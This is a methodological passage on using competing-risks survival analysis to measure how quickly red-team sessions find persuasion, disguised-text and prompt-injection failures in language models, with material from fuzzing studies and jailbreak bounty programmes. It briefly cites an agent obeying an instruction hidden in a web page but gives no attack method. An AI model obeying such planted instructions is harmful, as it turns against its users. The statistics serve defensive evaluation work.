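Estimating the hazard of a rare attack type precisely takes more testing. In the example, about 52 of every 100 sessions will end in a failure caused by persuasion, 21 in one caused by disguised text and 5 in one caused by prompt injection. The standard error of a constant hazard, as a fraction of the estimate, is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of failures, which gives 14% for persuasion and 45% for prompt injection. Reducing the figure for prompt injection to 20% would require 25 such failures, or about 480 sessions and 2,500 hours of testing.

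### Measuring the effect of a defence

Red teams often want to compare model versions, defences or groups of testers. The most direct method is to fit a separate Cox model to each cause-specific hazard. Each attack type then has its own baseline hazard and hazard ratio, so the models can represent a defence that lowers the hazard for persuasion without changing the hazard for prompt injection.

A pooled hazard ratio can average over a clear difference for one cause and a very small one for another, as Andersen and colleagues show in a study of 5,983 Danish patients who had left hospital alive after a heart attack. After adjusting for age, men's pooled hazard of death was 1.18 times that of women. The ratio was 1.34 for sudden death from heart disease and other cardiovascular causes, but only 1.05 for non-sudden cardiovascular deaths, with a 95% confidence interval that included 1.

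A cause-specific ratio doesn't show how much the defence changes the probability of each type of first failure. For that, the analyst has to combine the hazards of all the types, and the answer is a pair of curves instead of one number. Fine and Gray (1999), in *A proportional hazards model for the subdistribution of a competing risk*, offered a shortcut. They noted that clinicians find cumulative incidence easier to explain, and they built a regression model for it directly. The model uses a new quantity, the subdistribution hazard:

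λ_k(t) = −d log(1 − F_k(t)) / dt

In practice, the difference from a cause-specific hazard lies in the denominator. Sessions that have already failed by another type stay in it, as though they could still fail by type k. In the ten-session example, eight sessions are running when disguised text first succeeds at hour 2, so the cause-specific hazard is 1/8. Fine and Gray's method also counts the two sessions that persuasion ended at hour 1, which gives 1/10. At hour 4, the cause-specific hazard is 1/4. The Fine–Gray denominator is larger because it includes the four sessions that persuasion and prompt injection have ended. Two of these count for only 6/7 each, to allow for the chance that their testers would also have left after hour 2, as one tester in seven did. The denominator is 7.71, the estimate is 0.130, and the two steps together give

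1 − (1 − 0.100) × (1 − 0.130) = 0.217

which is the Aalen–Johansen incidence of disguised text. The strange denominator therefore leads to the right probability.

Keeping these sessions in the denominator has puzzled many statisticians, as Putter, Schumacher and van Houwelingen (2020), in *On the relation between the cause-specific hazard and the subdistribution rate*, acknowledge. They explain it with an exact formula:

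λ_k(t) = h_k(t) × S(t) / (1 − F_k(t))

The fraction is the share of sessions in the Fine–Gray denominator that are still running. It starts at 1 and falls as other attack types end sessions. With the constant hazards above, the fraction for disguised text falls to 0.28 by hour 10. The subdistribution hazard for disguised text therefore falls from 0.040 to 0.011 per hour, although its cause-specific hazard stays the same. An analyst who read the subdistribution hazard as the speed of the attack would wrongly conclude that the model had become more resistant.

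The formula also means that a defence with a constant ratio on one scale will usually have a changing ratio on the other, so in most cases at most one of the two regression models can be exactly right.

### A defence that lowers the hazard and raises the incidence

A defence can lower the hazard of one attack type and still raise its incidence. Suppose that a new filter cuts the hazard of persuasion from 0.10 to 0.02 per hour and the hazard of disguised text from 0.04 to 0.036, while the hazard of prompt injection stays at 0.01. The cause-specific ratio for disguised text is 0.9, which correctly reflects the filter's small benefit. But the ten-hour incidence of disguised text rises from 20.7% to 26.4%, because persuasion ends far fewer sessions before disguised text can. The incidence with the filter is lower for the first two hours and higher from hour 3 onwards. Over ten-hour sessions,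 a Fine–Gray model would give a ratio above 1 for disguised text.

Putter and colleagues found the same pattern in their HIV data for a genetic mutation that slows the disease. The mutation cut the cause-specific hazard of AIDS to 0.29 times its usual level. For the appearance of the more dangerous form of the virus, the cause-specific ratio was 0.78, but the Fine–Gray ratio was 1.02. Neither of these last two ratios differed significantly from 1, so the data don't establish that the mutation had opposite effects.

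In their hypothetical version, 30% of people without the mutation get AIDS and 30% get the new form of the virus in each of two rounds. The mutation reduces these figures to about 10% and 27%. Of 10,000 people without the mutation, 3,000 get the new form in the first round, which leaves 4,000 with neither, and 1,200 of those get it in the second. Of 10,000 people with the mutation, 2,700 get the new form in the first round, which leaves 6,300 with neither, and 1,701 of those get it in the second. In total, 4,401 people with the mutation get the new form, compared with 4,200 without it, even though the mutation lowers the risk in both rounds.

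The choice of model should depend on the decision it will inform. A developer asking whether the filter makes disguised text harder to use needs the cause-specific ratio, which doesn't change merely because persuasion ends fewer sessions. A red-team manager who wants to know how many of the next 100 sessions will end in disguised text needs the cumulative incidence. *For causal analysis of competing risks*, from the statistics training company Statistical Horizons, argues for using cause-specific hazards for causal questions. To study whether obesity raises the risk of death from heart disease, for example, it recommends treating deaths from other causes as censoring.

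The Fine–Gray model conveniently summarises an effect on a probability in one number, but fitting it separately to every attack type can produce incidences that total more than 100%. Suppose the baseline ten-hour incidences are 50% for persuasion and 30% for disguised text, and one group of testers has a Fine–Gray ratio of 3 for both. The group's predicted incidences are 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, and 1 − 0.7³, or 65.7%. They add up to 153%, although a session can have only one first failure. Incidences calculated from all the cause-specific hazards together can't total more than 100%, because they are shares of 1 − S(t).

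To help choose between the models, analysts can predict incidence curves from each and compare them with separate Aalen–Johansen curves for sessions with and without the defence. When Putter and colleagues did this with their HIV data, the cause-specific models came closer to the Aalen–Johansen curves, especially for the new form of the virus. The documentation for the survival package in R, a free statistics program, recreates the graphs and tables from Putter and colleagues' tutorial with newer software, so a red team can first test its code on a published example.

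### Right and wrong answers as competing events

In *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) use a competing-risks model to study how likely a language model is to answer a mathematics question correctly within a given length of response. They measure time in tokens, the fragments of text that a language model writes one at a time, instead of hours. A response can end with a correct or an incorrect answer, and one that reaches the limit of 4,096 tokens without finishing is right-censored.

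In one example, the task is to find the smallest odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1, which is 97. In one response, Qwen3-8B found the answer after 1,478 tokens. In another, it made an arithmetic mistake, rejected 97 and gave 353 after 3,032 tokens. In a third, it was still testing small primes when it reached the token limit.

Jiang and colleagues collected ten responses to each of 2,787 questions from each of ten model configurations. Only 3.4% of the 278,700 responses reached the limit. The team fitted its method, CRATER, to 1,400 of the questions and tested it on the other 1,387. CRATER estimates separate hazards for correct and incorrect answers. Each hazard depends on the question's content, and each configuration has its own pattern over time.

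The separate outcomes reveal a difference that the success rate hides. On the test questions, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3.5-9B had nearly the same share of correct answers:

| Configuration | Correct | Incorrect | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.3% | 11.7% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.2% | 2.1% | 9.7% |

When Qwen3-14B failed, it usually gave a wrong answer, whereas Qwen3.5-9B usually ran out of tokens. A higher token limit might help Qwen3.5-9B but could do little for Qwen3-14B.

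In every configuration, the hazard of a correct answer rose early in the response and then fell. In several, including both Qwen3 models, the hazard of an incorrect answer eventually exceeded it. After that point, a response that is still running is more likely to finish wrong than right at any given moment, even though the total number of correct answers keeps growing.

CRATER's predictions for new questions were slightly better than those of simpler models. Its average squared error was 0.091, compared with 0.094 when the hazards had to stay constant and 0.100 when the model also did not use the question. Letting the hazards change over time helped more in predicting the chance of at least one correct answer in up to ten attempts, at six different token limits. After the same statistical correction, the average prediction was off by 0.9 percentage points with changing hazards and 6.4 points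 with constant ones.

Without the correction, putting CRATER's predictions into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^K at a limit of 512 tokens gave a 90% chance of at least one correct answer in ten attempts. The observed figure was 51%, and the corrected prediction was 52%. Estimating the hazards well doesn't by itself justify treating repeated attempts, including repeated attacks, as independent draws with a known probability.

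Jiang and colleagues also used CRATER to choose a configuration and a token limit for each question before any model started to answer. Compared with always using the most accurate configuration at the full limit, this cut costs by 53%, while accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 96.4%. A simpler method, which copied the choices that had worked for similar questions, cut costs by 44% with the same accuracy. The prices were hypothetical, and CRATER mostly chose the full token limit, so the savings are weak evidence that modelling the time to each outcome helped.

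The conditions for CRATER were much easier than those a red team would face. Every response had the same limit, so the censoring was independent by design, and the researchers could generate hundreds of thousands of responses. In a red-teaming session, the tester decides which attack to try and for how long, so a low hazard may mean only that the tester seldom tried that attack. The outcomes also compete differently. A response in CRATER ends when the model gives 353 as its final answer, so it makes little sense to ask when that response would have reached 97, whereas a tester who has succeeded with persuasion can often go on to try prompt injection.

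## Treating other discoveries as censoring

A developer who is about to repair a persuasion weakness wants to know how soon prompt injection would succeed if persuasion no longer worked. The developer needs the net probability, which is the chance that testers would find a prompt injection by a given time if no other discovery could end the session. The cumulative incidence of prompt injection is unsuitable because it is low when testers usually find a persuasion failure first.

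Engineers have the same need. Lindqvist's *Competing Risks* (2006) gives the example of a machine part that a maintenance crew often services before it breaks. The records show only which came first, the service or the breakdown, but the best service schedule depends on how long the part would last without servicing.

An analyst who wants net probabilities treats session 2 like session 3, as a search for prompt injection that stopped early. Net probabilities are attractive because each depends on only one attack type. In the earlier ten-hour example, better persuasion lowered the incidence of disguised text from 20.7% to 14.7%, but the net probability of disguised text would have stayed at 33%.

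### When a discovery counts as censoring

Statisticians have long argued over whether a competing event is a form of censoring. Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018), in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings*, make the answer depend on which of two risks the analyst wants. Let a be the treatment, such as a particular defence, and let Y_t be 1 if the event of interest has happened by time t. The two risks are

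Pr(Y_t^(a) = 1), the risk without elimination of competing events

Pr(Y_t^(a, d=0) = 1), the risk under elimination of competing events

The first is the cumulative incidence. Once persuasion ends session 2, the analyst knows that prompt injection will never be that session's first failure, so no information is missing. The second is the net probability, where d = 0 stands for a hypothetical intervention that prevents every competing event. For this risk, the outcome of session 2 is unknown after hour 2, and the persuasion success is a censoring event.

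Young and colleagues illustrate the difference with a trial of estrogen for prostate cancer. Of 125 men on a high dose, 26 died of prostate cancer and 63 of other causes. Of 127 men on placebo, 35 died of prostate cancer and 54 of other causes. Both groups had 89 deaths. The high-dose group may have had fewer prostate cancer deaths because estrogen slows the cancer, or because it kills some men in other ways first. Comparing cumulative incidences gives the total effect, which includes both mechanisms. Comparing net probabilities would isolate the direct effect on the cancer, but it requires stronger assumptions.

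For both risks, the analyst can code persuasion successes as censored to estimate the cause-specific hazard of prompt injection, h_I(t), and this step doesn't require independence. Independence becomes necessary when the analyst converts that hazard into a net probability with the formula

1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ h_I(s) ds)

or reads it from one minus the Kaplan–Meier curve. Both calculations assume that the sessions persuasion ended would have gone on to find prompt injections at the same rate as the sessions still running. In the ten-session example, the figure of 34.4% for disguised text was far too high as a cumulative incidence. Under this assumption, it is a legitimate estimate of the net probability.

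This is the independent censoring assumption applied to discoveries instead of testers who leave. Andersen and colleagues point out that the two versions are formally identical, but that some ordinary censoring allows a check. When a study closes on a fixed date, the analyst also knows when observation would have ended for the people who died. Similarly, a red team that sets each session's budget in advance can check whether sessions with long budgets fail at the same rate as sessions with short ones. Nobody can run this check on persuasion successes, because the log doesn't record when persuasion would have worked in a session that prompt injection ended.

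### Tsiatis's theorem

To state the assumption exactly, statisticians give each session a latent failure time for every attack type. Let T_P be the time at which persuasion would succeed if nothing else could end the session, and let T_I be the same for prompt injection. The log shows only the smaller of the two and its type. The latent times are independent if

Pr(T_P > a, T_I > b) = Pr(T_P > a) × Pr(T_I > b)

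for all times a and b.

Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that first failures can't test this, however many of them there are. The proof builds an independent model that fits any data:

1. The first failures determine the cause-specific hazards h_P(t) and h_I(t).
2. Invent two independent latent times and give them h_P(t) and h_I(t) as their hazards.
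3. Among sessions with no failure by time t, the invented times produce persuasion failures at rate h_P(t) and prompt injection failures at rate h_I(t), which are exactly the rates in the data.

A model that treats attack types as independent will fit perfectly even if the true latent times are closely linked. Tsiatis warns that a good fit therefore does not confirm independence.

The error can be large. In an example from the same paper, the probability of outlasting one risk to time a and another to time b is exp(−0.1a − 0.2b − 0.02ab). Setting b to zero removes the second risk, so the true net probability of the first by time 10 is 1 − exp(−1), or 63%. But the first risk's cause-specific hazard is 0.1 + 0.02t, because subjects who have outlasted the second risk for longer are more vulnerable to the first. This hazard adds up to 2 by time 10, so an analyst who assumes independence gets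 1 − exp(−2), or 86%.

### Sessions that differ in an unmeasured way

In that example, assuming independence makes the net probability too high. In red-teaming, it is more likely to make it too low, because some sessions are easier than others for every kind of attack.

Suppose each session has an unobserved frailty Z that multiplies the hazards of both attack types. Persuasion has a hazard of 0.2Z per hour and prompt injection 0.1Z. Given Z, the times to failure from the two attack types are independent. Z follows a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, whose density is e^(−z). In a session with Z = 2, both hazards are twice their average.

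One integral gives most of the results. The average of exp(−cZ) over all sessions is

∫₀^∞ e^(−cz) e^(−z) dz = 1 / (1 + c)

If persuasion could not end a session, the chance of no prompt injection in ten hours would be the average of exp(−0.1 × 10 × Z). Here c = 1, so the chance is 1/2 and the true net probability of prompt injection is 50%.

With both attacks included, c = 0.3 × 10 = 3. The chance of no failure within ten hours is 1/4, so 75% of sessions fail by then. Persuasion always has twice the hazard of prompt injection, so it causes two-thirds of first failures. The cumulative incidences at ten hours are 50% for persuasion and 25% for prompt injection.

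An analyst who assumes independence starts from the cause-specific hazard. The easiest sessions fail first, so the average frailty of those still running falls to 1/(1 + 0.3t) by time t. The hazard of prompt injection is therefore

h_I(t) = 0.1 / (1 + 0.3t)

The hazard drops from 0.1 per hour at the start to 0.025 per hour at hour 10. The cumulative hazard over the ten hours is (1/3) × ln 4, or 0.462, so the estimated net probability is 1 − exp(−0.462), or 37%. The analyst's arithmetic is correct, and the independent model reproduces every first failure perfectly.

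The missing 13 points come from the sessions that persuasion ended. Of 1,000 sessions, persuasion ends 500 within ten hours, prompt injection ends 250, and the other 250 are still running. Had testers continued the 500 that persuasion ended, they would have found a prompt injection by hour 10 in 250 of them. The independent model predicts only about 120 because it treats each ended session like those still running, when the ended session has on average twice the frailty of those that continue past that moment.

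It is possible to avoid assuming anything about the dependence, at the price of a much vaguer answer. Bounds that Peterson published in 1976, which Lindqvist states as a formula, put the net probability between the cumulative incidence of the type and the probability of any failure:

F_I(t) ≤ Pr(T_I ≤ t) ≤ F(t)

The net probability can't be below the lower limit, because prompt injection succeeded by time t in the sessions where it came first. It would equal the lower limit if none of the sessions that persuasion ended by time t would have produced a prompt injection by then, and the upper limit if all of them would have. It can't be higher, because sessions with no failure by time t have no prompt injection by then either. In the example, the bounds at ten hours are 25% and 75%.

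Lindqvist also gives a version for constant hazards, adapted from Bedford and Meilijson. If the latent time for prompt injection has a constant hazard, that hazard must be at least the cause-specific hazard of prompt injection and less than the pooled hazard. Assuming independence gives the lowest value in this range, and so the most optimistic forecast. In an earlier example, where the hazards were 0.18 per hour for persuasion and 0.02 for prompt injection, the model had a 90% chance of lasting five hours after the persuasion repair if the two were independent. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from 90% down to just above 37%, the chance before the repair.

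### Skilled testers and weak targets

An unmeasured frailty can come from the tester or the target. An expert who knows how a model was trained may find failures quickly with both persuasion and prompt injection. A model version with generally poor safeguards may be vulnerable to both, and some forbidden requests are easier to get answered than others, whatever the method. Rowley (2017) explains that such hidden differences make censoring informative when they affect several risks together, and that survival data alone can't reveal the problem.

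Specialisation would have the opposite effect. If the best persuaders know little about prompt injection, early persuasion successes will remove the testers least likely to find a prompt injection, and assuming independence will overestimate the net probability of finding one. Dropout from medical studies is similarly ambiguous. *Relaxing the independent censoring assumption in the Cox proportional hazards model* notes that patients may leave because their health is failing or because they have improved.

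*Dependent competing risks and summary survival curves* (Slud and Rubinstein, 1983) calculates the error for populations made up of distinct groups. In one case, five equally common groups have death rates of 1 to 5, and each group's censoring rate is twice its death rate. At the times when true survival is 50%, 40% and 20%, the Kaplan–Meier curve gives 56%, 48% and 31%. When the censoring rates are reversed, so that the group with the highest death rate has the lowest censoring rate, the curve gives 44%, 32% and 9%.

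They found that the error was noticeable only when censoring was heavy and strongly related to the risk of death. They also examined 167 prostate cancer patients who had died of cardiovascular causes, counting heart attacks as the event and strokes and embolisms as censoring. At 51 months, the Kaplan–Meier estimate was 31.0%, and an estimate that adjusted for eight covariates was 30.9%. These results suggest that the error is small for common attack types, provided that dependence is no stronger in red-teaming. But for a rare type, censoring is heavy by definition. In the earlier ten-hour example, other attacks ended 73% of sessions and prompt injection ended only 5%.

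Dependence can also distort a comparison between defences. If a filter in the frailty example halves the hazard of persuasion in every session but doesn't affect prompt injection, the true net probability of prompt injection stays at 50%. But more of the easy sessions now reach hour 10 without a discovered failure, so the cause-specific hazard of prompt injection at that hour rises from 0.025 to 0.033. The net probability estimated under independence rises from 37% to 42%, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the filter had made prompt injection easier.

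Slud and Byar (1988) constructed a similar reversal in *How dependent causes of death can make risk factors appear protective*. Young and colleagues conclude more generally that a ratio of hazards usually can't be read as a causal effect, even in a randomised trial, because the treatment changes who is left to fail. This qualifies the advice from Statistical Horizons to use cause-specific hazards for causal questions. At the very start of a session, this selection hasn't happened yet, so the ratio for prompt injection in this example is correctly 1.

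### Adjusting for what the log records

If the log records what makes some sessions easier, the analyst can limit the independence assumption to sessions that are alike in those respects. The analyst can estimate separate net curves for experts and novices, for example, and average them. Another option is inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting, which weights the sessions still running so that they also represent similar sessions that other discoveries have ended.

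Suppose that 100 experts and 100 novices each run a session. In the first hour, persuasion ends 60 of the expert sessions and 20 of the novice sessions, and nobody finds a prompt injection. In the second hour, prompt injection succeeds in 20 of the 40 remaining expert sessions and 8 of the 80 remaining novice sessions, and persuasion ends no further sessions. The unweighted estimate of the probability of prompt injection is 28 out of 120, or 23%.

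But only 40% of experts are left, so each of their sessions should count 2.5 times. Each novice session should count 1.25 times, because 80% are left. The weighted estimate is

(20 × 2.5 + 8 × 1.25) / (40 × 2.5 + 80 × 1.25) = 60/200 = 30%

This is the average of 50% for experts and 10% for novices, as it should be when the two groups are the same size.

Real sessions need weights that change over time. For each short interval, the analyst estimates the probability that persuasion will succeed, given the log so far, and divides the session's weight by the probability that it won't. *Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands* estimates these probabilities separately for each arm of a clinical trial. A red team comparing two defences could do the same for each defence. The analyst then uses the weights in an ordinary Kaplan–Meier calculation.

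The first condition Young and colleagues set for this is exchangeability, which means that among sessions with the same log so far, those in which persuasion succeeds next would have found a prompt injection no sooner or later than the others. Recording only the tester's experience at the start is unlikely to be enough. When a model partially complies with a request, both attacks may be close to succeeding, so the log would need to record partial compliance as it happens.

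The second condition, positivity, means that sessions of every kind must have some chance of continuing without a persuasion success. If persuasion had ended all 100 expert sessions in the first hour, there would have been none left to weight, and we could not have estimated how experts would do at prompt injection. If it had ended 99, the remaining session would have counted 100 times, and the estimate would have depended largely on that one tester. *Methodologies for the Emulation of Biomarker-Guided Trials Using Observational Data*, a systematic review, lists such extreme weights among the method's main weaknesses.

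### Choosing a strength of dependence

Weights can't correct for a frailty that nobody measured. An analyst can instead assume several strengths of dependence and report how the answer changes.

Slud and Rubinstein propose a ratio that is fairly easy to think about. Its numerator is the hazard of prompt injection in sessions where persuasion has already succeeded, supposing that they continued. Its denominator is the hazard in sessions with no success of either kind. A ratio of 1 gives the Kaplan–Meier answer. For the frailty example, the ten-hour net probabilities are:

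| Assumed ratio | Net probability of prompt injection |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 1/2 | 32% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 46% |
| 3 | 52% |
| No upper limit | 75% |

The extreme values of the ratio give Peterson's bounds. Slud and Rubinstein suggest a range of 1/2 to 2 as a relatively weak assumption, and in their prostate cancer data it narrowed the bounds on survival at 51 months from 17–43% to 26–36%. In the frailty example, the same range gives bounds of 32–46%, which exclude the true value of 50% because the true ratio rises from 2 to 3 over the ten hours. A narrow range is therefore useful only if the red team has some reason to believe the ratio lies within it.

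A copula offers another way to express the assumption. It is a function that combines separate survival curves into a joint distribution. The Clayton copula, for example, has a single parameter θ for the strength of dependence:

Pr(T_P > a, T_I > b) = (S_P(a)^(−θ) + S_I(b)^(−θ) − 1)^(−1/θ)

Here S_P and S_I are the net survival curves for persuasion and prompt injection. *Identifiability and Estimation of Marginal Survival Functions for Dependent Competing Risks* (Zheng and Klein, 1996) showed that first failures are enough to recover the net curves if the copula is known. *Conditional copula graphic estimator for semi-competing risks data* (Sobhan and Acar, 2026) gives a formula for the estimate that also lets the dependence vary with a covariate, such as a tester's years of experience.

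In the frailty example, prompt injection always causes a third of first failures, and the formula reduces to

S_I(10)^(−θ) = 1 + (4^θ − 1)/3

where the 4 comes from the 1/4 chance of no failure. The gamma frailty in the example is a Clayton copula with θ = 1, so this gives S_I(10) = 1/2 and recovers the true net probability of 50%.

Few people have an intuition for θ, but it converts to Kendall's tau, which equals θ/(θ + 2) for this copula. To interpret tau, pick two sessions at random and ask whether the one that would fall to persuasion sooner would also fall to prompt injection sooner. Tau is the probability of yes minus the probability of no. The next table compares the Clayton copula with another common family, the Gumbel copula:

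| Kendall's tau | Clayton | Gumbel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 37% |
| 1/3 | 50% | 49% |
| 1/2 | 59% | 55% |
| 2/3 | 67% | 62% |

The strength of dependence matters more here than the family. Some researchers have tried to estimate it instead of assuming it. Zhang, Jung and Nam (2026) review this work in *Bootstrap-Aggregated Method-of-Moments Estimation* and explain that Tsiatis's result applies when the latent times can have any distribution. Restricting them to certain families, such as the Weibull, can make the dependence estimable, although earlier researchers found the estimates unstable.

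The information about dependence then comes from the assumed shape of the hazard. In the frailty example, the hazard of prompt injection falls by three-quarters over ten hours. An analyst who assumes a constant hazard within each session must attribute the fall to differences between sessions, and will find dependence. An analyst who assumes that the hazard falls within every session, because testers try their best ideas first, can fit the same data without dependence.

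### Covariates that affect one attack at a time

Covariates can also help to identify the dependence itself. Heckman and Honoré, in *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989), established conditions under which they overturn Tsiatis's result. Heckman and Taber, in *Econometric mixture models and more general models for unobservables in duration analysis*, restate the theorem for a model in which covariates x multiply each hazard:

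Pr(T_P > a, T_I > b | x) = K(exp(−Λ_P(a)φ_P(x)), exp(−Λ_I(b)φ_I(x)))

The Λ functions are baseline cumulative hazards, the φ functions are the multipliers, and K describes the dependence. The theorem has four conditions:

1. K is smooth, increases with both of its arguments and behaves regularly near the start of the session.
2. The baselines and multipliers have a fixed scale, which is only a convention.
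3. The covariates can produce every combination of positive values of φ_P and φ_I.
4. The baselines are differentiable and strictly increasing.

The proof recovers the unknown parts one at a time. At the start, no discovery has yet removed any sessions, so comparing early failure rates across covariate values gives the multipliers. Varying the two multipliers at a fixed time then determines K. Finally, when φ_P is close to zero, persuasion almost never succeeds, so the remaining failures directly show the timing of prompt injection.

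The third condition is the hardest to meet. A red team could come closer than most medical researchers by testing copies of a model with a persuasion filter set to different strengths. The team would also need a separate control for prompt injection, and neither control could affect the other attack. Even then, no filter covers the whole range from zero to infinity. K must also be the same for all covariate values, and this assumption would fail if the two attacks were more closely linked for novices than for experts.

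Abbring and Van den Berg's *The identifiability of the mixed proportional hazards competing risks model* relaxes the conditions for models in which dependence comes only from frailty, and extends the results to subjects observed several times, such as testers who run repeated sessions. Suppose the frailty in the earlier example belongs to the tester and never changes. A tester whose first session ended in a persuasion success after one hour would begin the next with an average prompt injection hazard of 0.154 per hour. The average would be 0.025 per hour for a tester who had gone ten hours without any success. Comparing second sessions could therefore reveal a link between attack types that no number of single sessions can.

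But proving that data could in principle determine a model doesn't guarantee a usable estimate. Heckman and Taber discuss a model that is identified in the usual sense but can't be consistently estimated.

### What it means to remove an attack

A net probability also depends on how the competing attack is removed. Consistency, the third condition in Young and colleagues' framework, requires a well-defined intervention. They note that nobody can specify an intervention that eliminates all deaths from other causes. Some competing events are easier to prevent, but not completely. In a study of hospital-acquired infections, for instance, discharge is a competing event, and a hospital could delay some discharges but wouldn't keep every recovered patient.

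Persuasion can stop being a competing risk in several ways. The developer might retrain the model to resist it, which could also change how the model responds to instructions hidden in a web page. The testers might stop trying persuasion and spend the time on prompt injection. Or they might keep using persuasion, record any success and carry on. Each change could give a different probability of finding a prompt injection by hour 10. The developer wants to know the first probability, and an estimate of either of the others applies only if retraining changes neither the model's response to prompt injection nor how the testers spend their time.

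Some statisticians would avoid the question. Lindqvist recounts that Prentice and colleagues rejected latent failure times because assumptions about them can't be tested with first-failure data, and recommended analysing the observable cause-specific hazards instead. The objection is especially strong when the first event is death. A man who has died of a heart attack has no later date on which he would have died of cancer, unless someone specifies a hypothetical world in which the heart attack didn't kill him.

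Lindqvist replies that it often makes sense to use knowledge of the underlying mechanism. For the serviced machine part, engineers might assume that the part gives a warning before it breaks, and that the crew's chance of noticing the warning doesn't depend on the part's age. The breakdowns that do occur are then a fair sample of all breakdown times. But the assumption has to suit the setting. In the frailty example, it would give prompt injection a net probability of 75%, which is 25 points too high.

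Red-teaming allows a more direct reply, because the model usually keeps running after a successful attack and the tester can continue. The time at which prompt injection would have worked in session 2 is hypothetical only because the tester stopped with three hours of the five-hour budget left.

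## When testing continues after the first failure

Many testers continue after finding a first failure. Anthropic has an ongoing bounty programme that pays outside researchers for universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI (2026) made its bounty for biological misuse ongoing in July 2026. A researcher in such a programme who succeeds with persuasion can report it and then try prompt injection. If everyone does this, the attack types need not be treated as competing risks, because each has its own discovery time and testers can observe them all.

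The precedent is fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer sends huge numbers of generated inputs to a piece of software to try to crash it. Fuzzers usually keep running after they find a bug.

### A separate curve for each bug

Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020) built *Magma*, a benchmark for comparing fuzzers. They put 118 real bugs that developers had already fixed back into seven widely used programs, and added code that records when an input triggers each one. They then ran each of seven fuzzers on every program ten times for 24 hours and ten times for seven days. For each bug, the Kaplan–Meier estimator gives the probability that a fuzzer has not found it by a given time.

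The campaign continues after a bug is triggered, so only the common time limit causes censoring. The curves can therefore be estimated without assuming anything about how the bugs are related.

The fuzzers triggered 43 bugs in the 24-hour campaigns, but 19 of these took more than 20 hours on average. The fuzzer honggfuzz was the fastest on the first day. In the longer campaigns, MOPT-AFL, another fuzzer, went on to trigger 11 more bugs, none of which honggfuzz found.

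Luo, Herrera and colleagues (2024), in *Make out like a (Multi-Armed) Bandit*, used Magma to compare schedulers, which decide what input a fuzzer should modify next. They ran ten 72-hour trials and compared the time to find each bug separately. One version of their scheduler beat a rival on 27 of 35 bugs, tied on six and lost on two. The rival found one of those two in about 3 hours, while their scheduler took 34. Similarly, an attack that is weak overall could still be the fastest way to find one particular failure.

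Even in Magma, the bugs compete a little, because Hazimeh and colleagues record only the first bug that each input triggers. They do this because a triggered bug can corrupt the program's memory and make everything that follows unreliable. In their example, a function copies text into a space that is too small. Text of one particular length also overwrites a stored number with zero, which triggers a second bug when the program divides by it. Magma records only the first. This usually has little effect, since the fuzzer soon sends another input. But if nearly every input that could reach the second bug triggers the first one beforehand, the second bug's curve will fall more slowly than it would in a program without the first.

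### Bugs that hide other bugs

One bug can hide another for months in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Google's fuzzer Syzbot has tested the kernel continuously since 2017. *SyzRetrospector* (Bursey, Amiri Sani and Qian, 2024) investigated why Syzbot often took so long to find bugs. One reason was blocking bugs, which typically crash the kernel before the fuzzer can reach another bug in the same part of the code. In one case, Syzbot kept hitting a common error in the code that runs virtual machines and missed a much rarer one. Developers fixed the common error on 28 May 2021, and Syzbot found the rare one on 29 August.

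For each of 559 bugs, the researchers worked backwards from the day Syzbot found it:

1. They rebuilt the kernel and the fuzzer as they stood on that day, and checked that the fuzzer could find the bug again.
2. They repeated the test on earlier versions, using binary search to locate the change that first made the bug findable.
3. They classified that change. If it had repaired another bug that kept appearing in the tests, they counted the other bug as a blocking bug.

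Blocking bugs had hidden 79 of the 559 bugs (14%). Another 54% had been hidden for other reasons, most often because the fuzzer had no description of the system calls it needed to reach them. The remaining 32% could be found from the start.

Syzbot took an average of 405 days to find a bug, and the bug was hidden for 331 of those days, or 82%. The 331-day average covers every cause of hiding, so it doesn't show how much of the delay came from blocking. If blocked bugs stayed hidden for as long as the average hidden bug, blocking would account for about 17% of the total delay, but they may have stayed hidden for a longer or shorter time.

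Bursey and colleagues checked 50 of the classifications by hand and found that 44 were right. The 14% may still be too low, because their sample could not include bugs that were still blocked when they gathered the data. They also found that a blocking bug rarely hides another bug completely. In a hazard model, a blocking bug multiplies the hidden bug's hazard by a number close to zero, and repairing the blocking bug restores that hazard.

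Google's fuzzing service for open-source software labels a bug a "fuzz blocker" if it occurs so often that it prevents testing of the code beyond it. In *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, Ding and Le Goues (2021) found this label on 1,773 of 16,211 bugs (11%). The median time to find a blocker was 0.6 days, compared with 3.3 days for other bugs, but developers took a median of 12 days to fix a blocker and 4 days to fix other bugs. The label is based on how often a bug occurs, so it doesn't prove that the bug hid other bugs.

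Blocking could also happen in red-teaming. An agent that obeys an instruction hidden in the first web page it reads may never open the second, where the testers have planted a different attack. But the kernel figures probably don't apply to red-teaming, because a red-teamer can start a new conversation and avoid the first page, whereas Syzbot couldn't easily avoid a common crash.

Sometimes the obstacle is the test setup. *InsightQL* (2025) describes a study of three software projects in which most of the main obstacles to fuzzing did not depend on the input. They came mainly from the code that connects the fuzzer to the software, so running the fuzzer longer would often not have helped. Similarly, a session in which the model can't open web pages gives no information about how long it takes to attack the model through a web page, however long the session lasts.

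### What happens after a discovery

Whether two discoveries compete depends on what the first one does to the search for the second:

| After the discovery | How to treat it |
|---|---|
| The session ends | Competing event |
| Testing continues on the same model version | Intermediate event, after which the hazards may change |
| The developer repairs the weakness | End of observation on the old version and a new start on the repaired one |
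| The platform bans the account | Right censoring, which may be informative |
| The same attack produces several failure modes | Simultaneous events |

One person's discovery can also end another person's session. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all five of the program's biology questions. Once somebody wins such a prize, the other participants have much less reason to continue.

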